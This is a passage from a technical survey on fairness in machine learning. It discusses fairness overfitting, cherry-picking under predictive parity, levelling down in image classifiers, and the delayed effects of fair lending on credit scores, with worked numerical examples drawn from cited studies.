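The penalty did help when the part of the network being trained was too small to memorise the images. Balancing the images also helped, and the two together worked best, though they lowered accuracy by about two points. In a second experiment, the model judged from a photograph whether someone was over 35. The same combination had a test gap of 3 points, compared with 14 when the whole network was trained with the penalty.

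*FIFA* (2022) also reports better results on new data, using a method that accounts for how far people are from the decision boundary. *Equal Improvability* (2022) found no overfitting in a large network on German credit data, though it used a different metric, which compares how easily rejected people in each group could improve enough to be approved.

### Small groups and small batches

Even a model that has memorised nothing can appear fairer or less fair than it is, because a gap measured on few people is mostly noise. This matters during training, since neural networks usually learn from small random batches of the data. If a batch contains n_A and n_B people from the two groups, and their true selection rates are p_A and p_B, the standard error of the measured gap is

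√[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

If a perfectly fair model selects 40% of each group, and a batch contains 80 people from A and 20 from B, the measured gap in selection rates has a standard error of 12 percentage points and will average about 10 points in either direction. With 50 people from each group, it would still average about 8. Equal opportunity is harder to measure because only people with a positive outcome count. A random batch of 128 celebrity photographs would contain about one blond man.

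*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) proves that the difference between the groups measured on a batch is right on average if every batch has fixed numbers of examples from each group. But a penalty uses the size of the difference and ignores its direction, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel out, and the procedure partly penalises noise.

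The size of the whole training set matters too. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, derive an upper limit on how much the demographic-parity gap can be expected to grow between training and new data. In its simplest form, with n people in the training set, it is

growth ≤ √[ (n/2) × E[(1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))²] × I ]

E is the average over possible training sets, and I is the mutual information between the trained model and the training records, a measure of how much the model has memorised. The sum in the inner brackets limits how far the measured gap can move when one person is replaced. It is about 0.004 with 500 people in each group, and 0.020 with 950 in one and 50 in the other. The unequal groups therefore allow the gap to grow five times as much for the same amount of memorising. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest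 combination of group and outcome, such as the blond men.

Laakom and colleagues tested several methods on the COMPAS criminal records and found that the gap grew on new data for all of them, most when there were few records. With some penalties it grew twice as much as with ordinary training. They then drew half of every batch from each group, which reduced the test gap. With 2,500 training records and gender as the sensitive trait, the gap fell from 2.6 points to 0.3 for a direct penalty on the difference in predictions, and from 9.8 to 0.8 for a penalty on statistical dependence. For the method of Kamishima and colleagues it fell only from 13.6 to 12.6. Balancing draws the same few people more often without adding information about others like them, and it achieved less with 250 records, where the direct penalty's gap fell only from 5.6 to 4.2.

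### Models that a weighted sum cannot reach

Even with unlimited data and an exact measure of the gap, a bank that uses a penalty could still fail to get the model it wants. On a chart with the gap on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis, each available model is a point. The Pareto front runs from the top left, where the gap is small and the error large, to the bottom right. All points with the same value of error + λ × gap lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, more steeply for larger λ. Minimising the sum means sliding this line as far towards the bottom-left corner as it can go while still touching a model.

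If the front curves towards that corner everywhere, each of its points is the line's last contact for some λ. Where the front bulges away from the corner (a concave stretch), the last contact can be either end of the bulge but never a model between them. The bank's model 3 lies on such a stretch, so no value of λ selects it, and more careful tuning would not help.

The bank can reach any point on the straight line between models 1 and 2 by choosing between them at random, as in the earlier coin toss, and varying the odds. This line runs below the bulge, so some mixture is better than any given model on the bulge, and a bank that accepts mixtures loses nothing by minimising a weighted sum. A bank that does not accept them needs a constraint or Chebyshev scalarisation to reach the models on the bulge.

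The limit also matters less for simple models. Lohaus and colleagues proved that if the objective is strongly convex, the gap changes continuously with λ, so every gap between the two extremes is attainable, though not necessarily at the lowest possible error. The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their objectives are not convex.

### When the applicants change

The limit of Laakom and colleagues, like the guarantee for reductions, assumes that new people come from the same population as the training data. A bank's applicants may change with the economy, its advertising or its competitors. Suppose the bank is using model 2, and a recession reduces the share of group B who would repay from 30% to 20%. The model still approves 80% of the good borrowers in B and 23% of the bad ones, so its approval rate for the group falls from 40% to 34%. The selection gap grows from 10 points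 to 16, and precision in group B falls from 60% to 47%. The gaps in true and false positive rates stay the same, but they would change too if the good borrowers became different, for example because more of them were self-employed.

A small change in the data can be enough to undo a fairness gain. In a face recognition experiment, Cherepanova and colleagues adjusted training so that the network would separate women's faces more sharply. On new photographs of people in the training data, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4. On photographs of people not in the training data, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, and accuracy for women dropped from 90.7% to 85.7%, even though both sets of photographs came from the same celebrity collection.

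The bank can watch for such changes by recomputing the selection gap on current applicants. Equal opportunity is harder to monitor, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Constrained training in 2025

Khatti and colleagues tried to solve the surrogate problem with a smooth curve, φ, that closely follows the jump at the threshold. It rises from 0 for people clearly below the threshold to 1 for people clearly above it. They prove that if the surrogate gap is at most ε, and φ is within γ of 0 or 1 for every person, then the real gap on the same data is at most ε + γ. For example, if ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, the real gap is at most 3 percentage points.

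The curve has to be steep for this to work. The standard sigmoid, a common S-shaped curve, runs only from 0.38 to 0.62 when scores lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The ratio between two groups' averages then can't fall below 0.61, so any model meets a constraint that requires a ratio of at least 0.6. In the experiments, the ratios fell far short of their targets with the standard sigmoid, but closely matched them after Khatti and colleagues made it 50 times steeper.

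Khatti and colleagues used the Adult data and records of law students' bar exams, and required the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher. On Adult, accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 75.6% for predicting a low income for everyone. On the law data, it was 90.1%, compared with 89.1% for predicting that everyone passes. Adding a second fairness constraint on Adult reduced accuracy to 75.7%, barely above the 75.6% baseline. Constraints were easier to control than penalties. On the law data, raising the weight on the fairness penalty sometimes made the model less fair, which they attribute to the optimisation problem becoming harder to solve as the weight grows. One training run on Adult took over six hours on a laptop with their preferred surrogate curve, compared with two and a half hours with the covariance constraint.

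All these results are for training data. Khatti and colleagues state that fairness was similar on test data, but they plot only accuracy there. The fairness results may be useful too, because *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) found that constraints close to the exact metric can produce models that place many people almost on the threshold, where a slight change in the data reverses decisions and reopens the gap. The condition on γ rules out the very closest cases, but with the steep sigmoid, a score only 0.1 above the threshold counts as clear of it.

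Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, report fairness on test data. They used US census records to predict whether 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned over $50,000, and compared white people with everyone else. Four algorithms limited the difference between the two groups' average prediction losses. The table gives the resulting selection gaps, averaged over ten runs.

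| Method | Gap in training (points) | Gap on test (points) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.0 | 19.6 | 20.9% |
| Penalty on accuracy differences | 18.2 | 18.2 | 21.1% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 16.4 | 17.2 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 16.6 | 11.6 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 14.8 | 16.6 | 22.3% |
| Switching subgradient | 19.2 | 20.6 | 21.2% |

With this small network, most selection gaps hardly changed between training and test. The larger problem was that the constraint applied to losses, not selection rates. The switching subgradient method satisfied the constraint best in training, yet its selection gap was slightly larger than that of ordinary training. Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two Lagrangian methods the best compromise, but the plain version's gap in predictive values (precision, and the matching figure for people predicted to earn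 less) rose from an average of 11 points in training to 44 on test data.

In a second experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues compared five groups by marital status, using census records from Virginia. A penalty kept all five groups within the allowed difference in training, but on test data the divorced group eventually exceeded it. Three constrained methods stayed within the limits with similar overall performance, and were less sensitive to their settings than the penalty was to λ. None of the three has been proven to work on neural networks of this kind, and the researchers know of no algorithm that has.

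## Can the optimal model choose the wrong people within a group?

Suppose a company must hire equal numbers of men and women. It could hire the five best men and then pick five women at random. Favier and Calders use this example to show that a model can meet a fairness metric exactly and still treat people badly. The best-qualified women lose jobs to less qualified ones, and if the new hires struggle, colleagues who thought women unsuited to the work will feel their prejudice is confirmed.

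Researchers use "cherry-picking" to mean selecting a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group while satisfying a fairness metric. They have usually described it as a trick a dishonest developer might use. In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders ask whether an honest developer could get the same result just by optimising for accuracy and a small gap between groups.

By their definition, a model does not cherry-pick if, for any two people x and x′ in the same group,

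if P(Y = 1 | x) < P(Y = 1 | x′), then P(Ŷ(x′) = 0 | Ŷ(x) = 1) = 0

In other words, whenever the model selects someone, it also selects everyone in the same group who has a better chance of a positive outcome. A model that applies one threshold to the true probabilities within each group meets this condition, even if the thresholds differ between groups.

### An admissions example

Suppose two-thirds of the men a university admits go on to graduate. The university wants predictive parity, so its precision for women must also be two-thirds. It has 100 female applicants and 30 places for them. Of these applicants, 40 have a 0.9 chance of graduating, 30 have a 0.6 chance and 30 have a 0.2 chance.

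| | Applicants | Best 30 | Parity, 30 places | Parity, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a 0.9 chance | 40 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Women with a 0.6 chance | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Women with a 0.2 chance | 30 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30 | 86 |
| Expected graduates | 60 | 27 | 20 | 57 |
| Precision | | 90% | 67% | 67% |

If the university takes the best 30 women, their precision is 90%, which is too high for parity. To lower it without adding places, the university has to replace strong candidates with weaker ones. In the table, it admits ten women with a 0.2 chance of graduating while rejecting 50 women with better prospects, and it expects seven fewer graduates. It could instead admit seven women with a 0.9 chance and 23 with a 0.6 chance, and still expect about 20 graduates. An objective that counts only graduates and dropouts gives both selections nearly the same value.

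Without the limit on places, the university can lower its threshold instead. It then admits about 86 women and rejects nobody in favour of a weaker woman.

### Why precision is different

To find out which metrics can force this, Favier and Calders use the mathematics of cake-cutting, which studies how to divide something among people who value its parts differently. The applicants are the cake, and the labels "admit" and "reject" are the players. The "admit" slice is worth the number of people in it who would graduate, and the "reject" slice is worth the number in it who would not. Each possible model is then a point on a chart, with correct rejections on the horizontal axis and correct admissions on the vertical axis.

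Known theorems about cake-cutting show that the attainable points on this chart form a convex region, with no holes or dents. The models on its upper-right edge are the ones that use a single threshold, and no other model makes more correct decisions of both kinds than they do. Favier and Calders prove that a model cherry-picks if one could increase both kinds of correct decision at once. The best 30 women give 27 correct admissions and 37 correct rejections. The 30 women chosen for parity give only 20 and 30, so their point lies inside the region.

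When a model cherry-picks, the developer can always correct this under three fairness metrics without changing the rate that the metric equalises. Under demographic parity, the developer can swap a weaker admitted candidate for a stronger rejected one, which improves both admissions and rejections and leaves the selection rate unchanged. Under equal opportunity, the developer can hold the number of correct admissions fixed and reduce the number of wrong ones. Under equal false positive rates, the developer can hold the number of wrong admissions fixed and increase the number of correct ones. So for each of these metrics, some optimal model never cherry-picks, whatever measure of performance the developer uses. Earlier theorems had established this only for one family of performance measures.

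The general condition is

∂F/∂η × ∂F/∂ρ ≤ 0

where F is the rate that the metric compares between groups, η is the share of correct rejections and ρ the share of correct admissions. It means that F never rises with both.

Precision does rise with both, so correcting the cherry-picking also breaks parity. A precision of two-thirds means two correct admissions for every wrong one. On the chart for the 100 women, the models with this precision form a straight line. The line starts where the university admits nobody, crosses the inside of the region, and reaches the edge only where it admits 86 women, so every selection between those two points involves cherry-picking.

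Favier and Calders generalise this to any strict measure of quality, one that rises whenever one kind of correct decision increases and the other does not fall. If a fairness metric compares such a measure between groups, and the measure is not the same for every threshold model, there are groups and a performance measure for which every optimal model cherry-picks. The proof constructs a large group and a small one whose outcomes are slightly harder to predict. The large group's best model determines the value that the small group must match. Favier and Calders then choose a performance measure that, among the small group's models with this value, is highest for a cherry-picking model. Because the group is small, passing over some of its members lowers overall performance less than changing the model for everyone else.

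Even a common performance measure can lead the optimal model to pass over stronger candidates. Suppose that men's precision stays at two-thirds, and that the university judges its decisions about women by the geometric mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of future dropouts whom it rejects). Developers often use this measure when one outcome is rare. With no limit on places, the best selection with the required precision now contains 60 women, of whom 40 are expected to graduate. The university could admit all 40 women with a 0.9 chance and 20 with a 0.2 chance, while rejecting all 30 with a 0.6 chance. If it used plain accuracy instead, the best selection would be the 86 women, and nobody would be passed over.

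In Favier and Calders' own numerical example, the best option can instead be to admit no women. The university values each graduate at 1, and each place costs t. If t is above two-thirds, every group of women with the required precision costs more than it is worth. But a university with accurate scores and such high costs would admit only men whose chance of graduating was above t, so their precision would also be above two-thirds. The example therefore works only because something else fixes the men's admissions.

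Equalised odds can also force cherry-picking, even though equalising either of its two rates alone does not. Favier and Calders credit Hardt and colleagues with showing this first. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 20%, the best possible true positive rate is 80% for men and 60% for women. If the women's model achieves that 60%, the men's true positive rate must fall to 60% at the same false positive rate, which means rejecting some men in favour of weaker ones. This does not happen when both groups can reach the same pair of rates with ordinary thresholds.

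These are existence results. Favier and Calders say they do not claim that every optimal model cherry-picks, or that cherry-picking happens for every division into groups. They expect it to be fairly common, because data about marginalised groups are often of lower quality, as in their proof. They leave open how often it happens, since measuring that would require almost perfect knowledge of people's true chances.

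### When the strongest applicants are rejected

The admissions example held the men's precision fixed. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, let the decision-maker choose thresholds for both groups and look for the most profitable way to achieve predictive parity. They find that the best rule for a group depends on whether the shared precision is above or below that group's base rate. If it is above, the best rule is an ordinary threshold. If it is below, it is to select everyone up to a certain score and reject everyone above it.

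For example, the female applicants have a base rate of 60%, so admitting all 100 gives a precision of 60%. Suppose the men's precision were only 55%, and the university gained from every extra student at that precision. To lower the women's precision to 55% while admitting as many women as possible, the university would have to reject those who raise the average most. It would reject about 14 of the women with a 0.9 chance and admit all the other women, including all 30 with a 0.2 chance.

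In a lending example by Baumann and colleagues, the optimal model under a requirement of equal precision rejects one group's safest borrowers. The bank earns 7 on each loan that is repaid and loses 3 on each default, so without a fairness constraint it lends to everyone whose chance of repaying is above 30%. One group has a base rate of 39%, and the other, which is a tenth of the size, has a base rate of 60%. Without the constraint, precision is 51% in the large group and 63% in the small one. The most profitable shared precision is 56%, which is below the small group's base rate. To reach it, the bank rejects the members of the small group whose chance of repaying is above 84%, about an eighth of the group, and lends to the rest. When the two groups are the same size, the most profitable shared precision is 60%, and the optimal model lends to everyone above a threshold in each group.

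They also tested three ways of weighting mistaken releases against mistaken detentions on the COMPAS criminal records, where selection means detention. None of the optimal rules under predictive parity released the highest-risk defendants while detaining others from the same group. But the results could still be harsh. When releasing a future reoffender counted as ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend, the unconstrained optimal rule detained everyone whose risk was above 15%. Under predictive parity, the threshold rose to 27% for white defendants and fell to 5% for everyone else.

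A stricter metric, sufficiency, makes cherry-picking almost unavoidable. It requires predictive parity and also equal false omission rates, meaning that the same share of the rejected people in each group would have had a positive outcome. Suppose that two-thirds of the men the university admits would graduate, and half of those it rejects. If s is the share of women it admits, matching both figures requires

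0.6 = s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/2

so s must be 0.6. The university has to admit exactly 60 women, 40 of whom should graduate, although a single threshold with this precision would admit 86. Baumann and colleagues prove that optimal rules under sufficiency pass over stronger candidates in every group except one.

A developer can check in advance whether predictive parity is safe, using a condition from *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022). If the best model without a fairness constraint has a precision in every group at least as high as the highest base rate of any group, then every optimal model under predictive parity uses ordinary thresholds. A lender that approves only applicants with at least an 86% chance of repaying meets this condition as long as no group's base rate is above 86%.

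Baumann and colleagues' lending example fails the test because the large group's precision of 51% is below the small group's base rate of 60%. The example also fails when the groups are the same size, even though ordinary thresholds are then optimal, so a failure is a warning, not proof of a problem. Small, highly qualified groups are most at risk. Zeng and colleagues recommend choosing another metric when a case fails the test. Their theorem does not cover selection for a fixed number of places, the cause of the trouble in the admissions example.

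### When the model does not know the group

The theorems show that demographic parity is safe when the optimal model is chosen from all possible models, including those that use a person's group. A model that doesn't use group membership has to favour one group through other features. People in the same group differ in those features, so the model can choose the wrong people within it.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) demonstrate the effect with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women five. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, using hair length and experience as features but not gender. The classifier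 nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with over 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

A second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at a US university. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues added bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained a model on half of the applications and tested it on the other half. The remaining features, such as country of origin and research interests, revealed little about gender. The constraint, which was meant to help women, changed 43 of the roughly 4,500 test applicants from admission to rejection, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Many of the applicants who gained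 were men whose features resembled those of women.

The effect should be smaller when the other features reveal the group almost perfectly, as in photographs of faces. A model can then work out each person's group and apply something close to a separate threshold for each group. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found evidence that neural networks do this. They trained networks to recognise traits such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty on the demographic-parity gap between, for example, men and women. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict the sensitive group from the network's last layer. They tried 12 penalty weights for each of 72 pairs of trait and group, and in 71 pairs a heavier penalty tended to make the group easier to predict. When the network was judging attractiveness, the classifier's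 accuracy in predicting gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

Next, they trained a network with two outputs, one for the trait and one for gender, and found a weighted sum of the two that imitated the penalised network. The sum matched it about as closely as another penalised network trained from a different random start did. They then used the sum to estimate what would happen if a person appeared to belong to the other gender, replacing each person's gender output with the other group's median. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest attractiveness models, while retraining with a new random start changed only about 7%.

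Even a network that infers gender almost perfectly leaves some people worse off. If it misclassifies a woman as a man, she faces the threshold for men, like the short-haired women in the hiring simulation.

### How much the order changes

Cherry-picking can be hard to detect from a model's own scores. If training with a fairness term has scored a weaker candidate above a stronger one, a single threshold on those scores will still appear to select the strongest candidates. Favier and Calders warn that choosing thresholds afterwards would not repair such a ranking. Comparing the ranking with that of a model trained without the fairness term is one way to look for the problem.

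Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, made this comparison for seven methods on five datasets, using the methods' default settings. They compared rankings rather than decisions because the number of people selected varied too much between models. On the Adult data, the ordinary network predicted a high income for 24.7% of people, the network with adversarial training for 16.1%, and one post-processing method for 39.3%. If they had compared decisions, some people would have lost a favourable one simply because a model selected fewer people overall.

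They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.78 means that 11% of pairs changed order. The table converts the results for two in-processing methods into these percentages, counting only pairs from the same group. The Meta Fair Classifier takes the chosen fairness metric as an input. The protected group is women for the two censuses, Black defendants for COMPAS, non-white students for the bar exam, and boys for the school data.

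| Data | Adversarial: protected group | Adversarial: other group | Meta Fair: protected group | Meta Fair: other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11% | 9% | 18% | 17% |
| COMPAS | 4% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Dutch census | 9% | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Bar exam | 5% | 5% | 94% | 87% |
| School maths | 13% | 16% | 8% | 10% |

In most cases, between 3% and 18% of pairs changed order. On the bar exam data, the Meta Fair Classifier almost reversed the ranking, which looks more like a breakdown in training than a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Group-specific thresholds left the order unchanged. But another post-processing method achieves equalised odds by randomly flipping decisions within each group, so it can reject a strong candidate and select a weak one without changing any scores.

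The percentages in the table include reordering that isn't cherry-picking, because some reordering improves the ranking and some comes from the randomness of training. On Adult, adversarial training raised the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men. Goethals and colleagues had not tuned the original network, which may have left room for improvement. On COMPAS, the AUC fell slightly in both groups. In the face experiments of Lohaus and colleagues, the randomness of training changed about 7% of decisions.

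Reordering people within a group can be right if the data are biased within that group. Suppose an employer's past ratings marked down mothers but not other women. A fair model should move mothers up relative to other women, which no single threshold for women could do. Goethals and colleagues prove that if the bias lowers everyone's scores in a group without changing their order, the fair optimum needs only a separate threshold for each group. They object that many methods reorder people without assuming any bias within groups, so nobody can explain why a particular person moved down. A follow-up, *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024), also concludes that reordering should not be an expected outcome of these methods.

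More recent work has measured inequality rather than order within groups. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) examined a language model's job and music recommendations and found that their quality always varied more within groups of users than between them. This shows how much a group metric can miss, but not that optimising for one makes matters worse.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) compares methods that optimise for fairness, using an index that splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. In tests on Adult and on US census data about public health insurance, only one of the in-training fairness methods, CNACR, reduced inequality within groups compared with an ordinary classifier. Its reductions, averaged over 100 runs, ranged from about 3% to 11%.

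## Does closing the gap between groups make anyone better off?

Under the bank's model 1, a good borrower has an 83% chance of a loan in group A and a 70% chance in group B. The bank could achieve equal opportunity by raising B's rate to 83%, lowering A's rate to 70%, or refusing every loan. The fairness term has the same value in all three cases because the gap is zero. Only the prediction error differs between them, and it counts mistakes across the whole population, regardless of group.

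Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The phrase comes from moral philosophy, where it names an objection to egalitarianism. For example, a government could end inequality in public housing by abolishing public housing. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that developers who enforce fairness metrics often level down without intending to.

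### Two ways to equalise a cancer screen

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts patients' risk of lung cancer and has a lower true positive rate for Black patients than for white patients, so it misses a larger share of their future cancers. The developers can help Black patients by flagging more of those the system was least certain about. This causes some unnecessary scans, but a missed cancer is much worse. At some point, flagging more people would make the system too inaccurate. If a gap remains, the developers can close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Some of those patients will develop cancer without any follow-up, and no Black patient benefits.

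The paper gives no figures for this example, but a small calculation shows why optimisation leads to this result. Suppose 100 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and the system flags everyone whose estimated risk is above 50%. It finds 80 of the white patients' cancers and 60 of the Black patients'. Twenty white patients are just above the threshold, with a 55% risk. Among the Black patients below it, 20 have a 45% risk, 20 have a 35% risk and 16 have a 25% risk.

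Flagging the Black patients with a 45% risk finds nine cancers but causes 11 false alarms, a net increase of two mistakes. No longer flagging the white patients with a 55% risk avoids nine false alarms but misses 11 cancers, which also adds two mistakes. Together, these changes close the gap. The alternative is to flag all 56 Black patients and keep the decisions for white patients unchanged.

| | White patients' cancers found | Black patients' cancers found | Total found | Extra mistakes |
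|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 80 | 60 | 140 | 0 |
| Change both groups | 69 | 69 | 138 | 4 |
| Flag more Black patients only | 80 | 80 | 160 | 16 |

Training for accuracy with equal true positive rates would select the system in the second row, which finds fewer cancers than the original. Treating a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm would lower the threshold, but reclassifying the borderline patients on either side of it would still increase the weighted error least.

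Mittelstadt and colleagues identify this as the cause of levelling down. A metric such as equal opportunity requires two rates to match but doesn't specify what they should be, so maximising accuracy favours changing the decisions in the least certain cases in both groups. They cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this is optimal when scores are calibrated. Mittelstadt and colleagues also use "levelling down" more broadly than the definition above. In the second row, Black patients gain nine diagnoses and white patients lose 11. They still count that loss as levelling down, because the gain did not depend on it.

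They call the wider pattern "strict egalitarianism by default". Strict egalitarianism is the view that equality is all that matters when something is shared out. They argue that few developers hold this view, but that developers act as if they did because their tools measure only differences between groups. The label is slightly too strong, since the objective also includes accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure of how well off either group is, as the table shows. Papers on fairness methods tend to report only overall accuracy and the gap, so readers cannot tell which group gained or lost.

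### Image classifiers that got worse for both groups

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, did report results for each group. They trained networks to recognise traits such as glasses and smiling in celebrity photographs, and compared men with women. One method they tested penalised the equal-opportunity gap. The table gives averages over 13 traits.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
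|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, better-off group | 73.9% | 56.1% |
| True positive rate, worse-off group | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| Gap (points) | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Accuracy, better-off group | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, worse-off group | 90.1% | 87.9% |

The penalty removed more than two-thirds of the gap, but the network became worse at recognising these traits in both groups. The accuracy gap grew from 4.3 points to 6.6 because nearly all the loss of accuracy was in the group whose accuracy was already lower.

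Zietlow and colleagues blame the memorisation described earlier, which leaves the penalty little to correct on the training images. Unfairness on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group, which the penalty does not measure. But anything that makes the network worse overall can shrink the gap, because a network that guesses at random has equal true positive rates across groups. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the penalty may work partly by adding noise to training.

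All seven existing methods tested reduced accuracy for the less accurate group, but two increased the lower true positive rate. The better of these, domain-independent training, raised the lower rate from 57.1% to 66.1% and the higher rate from 72.3% to 75.6%, while reducing overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. So levelling down is not inevitable, even in large networks.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-off group, and designed a method that trains on extra synthetic images of that group. The method raised the group's accuracy by only 0.2 points, lowered the group's true positive rate by 1.6 points, and widened the equal-opportunity gap from 12.5 to 14.3 points. In a medical test, where missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, the lower true positive rate would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

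### Is it a zero-sum game?

Most fairness research uses tables of personal records, such as the Adult census data, and simpler models than those used for images. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether levelling down also happens with this kind of data and model. They applied eight methods to 32 tasks, each with one sensitive trait, and ran each of the 256 combinations 20 times. The tasks came from five datasets on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. The table counts the combinations in which a rate changed by a statistically significant amount. The "privileged" group is the one that traditionally receives favourable decisions.

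| | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, privileged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Selection rate, unprivileged group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| True positive rate, privileged group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 142 | 103 | 11 |

The unprivileged group usually gained and the privileged group usually lost, so Chen and colleagues call the methods zero-sum and contrast them with the levelling down in image classifiers. They suggest that generalisation explains the difference. Their models had an average training error of 9%, so there were mistakes to redistribute during training, and the effects on each group carried over to new data.

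"Zero-sum" describes the direction of the changes better than their size. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial training lowered the privileged group's average selection rate from 48.9% to 46.2% but raised the unprivileged group's only from 34.8% to 35.4%. FairSMOTE, which rebalances the training data, lowered the privileged group's rate by about the same amount and raised the unprivileged group's by nearly five points.

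A further experiment suggests that many of the losses were unnecessary. MirrorFair, the most effective of the eight methods, trains one model on the real data and another on a version with changed sensitive traits, then combines their predictions. Chen and colleagues applied it only to the unprivileged group and kept the original decisions for everyone else. The privileged group's selection rate was higher than under ordinary MirrorFair in 19 of the 32 tasks and lower in one, while the unprivileged group's was unchanged in 31. Accuracy was about the same. But the selection gap was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one, so a developer comparing the two versions by that metric would choose ordinary MirrorFair, which leaves people worse off.

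The privileged group's losses had therefore done little or nothing for the unprivileged group, which is levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' broader sense. In their own test, which used Fairlearn's introductory example and a more flexible model, one group's rates also rose while the other's fell. The two papers differ more over what to call this pattern than over whether it occurs.

Sparing the privileged group has the drawback of increasing the number of people selected. The overall selection rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than with the original models, compared with 2.3 points higher for ordinary MirrorFair. A court has no fixed number of releases, so it could release one more defendant in a hundred, but a university with a fixed number of places could not admit extra students.

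### When a loan makes the borrower worse off

The methods also raised the unprivileged group's false positive rate in 156 of the 256 combinations. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit, because a positive prediction means a favourable decision. That is doubtful for loans, where a false positive is a borrower who defaults. Default damages the borrower's credit score, which makes the next loan harder to get.

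Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this effect. If a borrower with score x repays with probability ρ(x), the expected change in that borrower's score is

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting. The average change for a group is

Δμ = Σₓ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. In this model, rejected applicants' scores stay the same on average.

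If repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150, a loan raises their expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits on average only when that chance is above 80%. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, 30 have a 50% chance and 30 have a 30% chance. The bank lends to the safest first.

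| Share of the group that gets a loan | Lowest chance of repaying among borrowers | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 |
| 70% | 50% | +3.0 |
| 85% | 30% | −9.4 |

A bank that maximises profit might lend to 20% of one group. If demographic parity raises this to 40%, the group's average credit score rises more than it would have without the constraint. At 70%, the average still rises, but by less than it would have without the constraint, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 85%, the average falls, which they call active harm. Demographic parity requires only that the two groups' lending rates match, so a common rate of 85% meets it as well as one of 40%.

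Equal opportunity can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues prove that either metric can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that demographic parity sometimes causes a decline when equal opportunity does not. A bank without a fairness constraint causes no decline as long as it is more cautious than its borrowers need it to be, as in this example. Replacing the strict constraint with a penalty gives qualitatively the same results. Experiments with US credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, although the researchers assumed, rather than observed, how lending affected those scores.

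These results do not show that parity usually harms borrowers. Liu and colleagues themselves point out that if a bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, it lends to too few of them, and a fairness constraint is less likely to push lending too far. Their main model also covers only credit scores after one round of lending, so it leaves out what borrowers did with the money. Someone who used a loan to keep a business open for two years may not regret it, even after defaulting.

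### Equality at zero

A constraint can also reduce what the two groups receive in total. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports simulations of a platform that chooses whether to show people a valuable advertisement, such as one for a job. Men and women are equally likely to click on it, but other advertisers pay more to reach women, so the platform gives up more money when it shows the job ad to a woman than when it shows it to a man.

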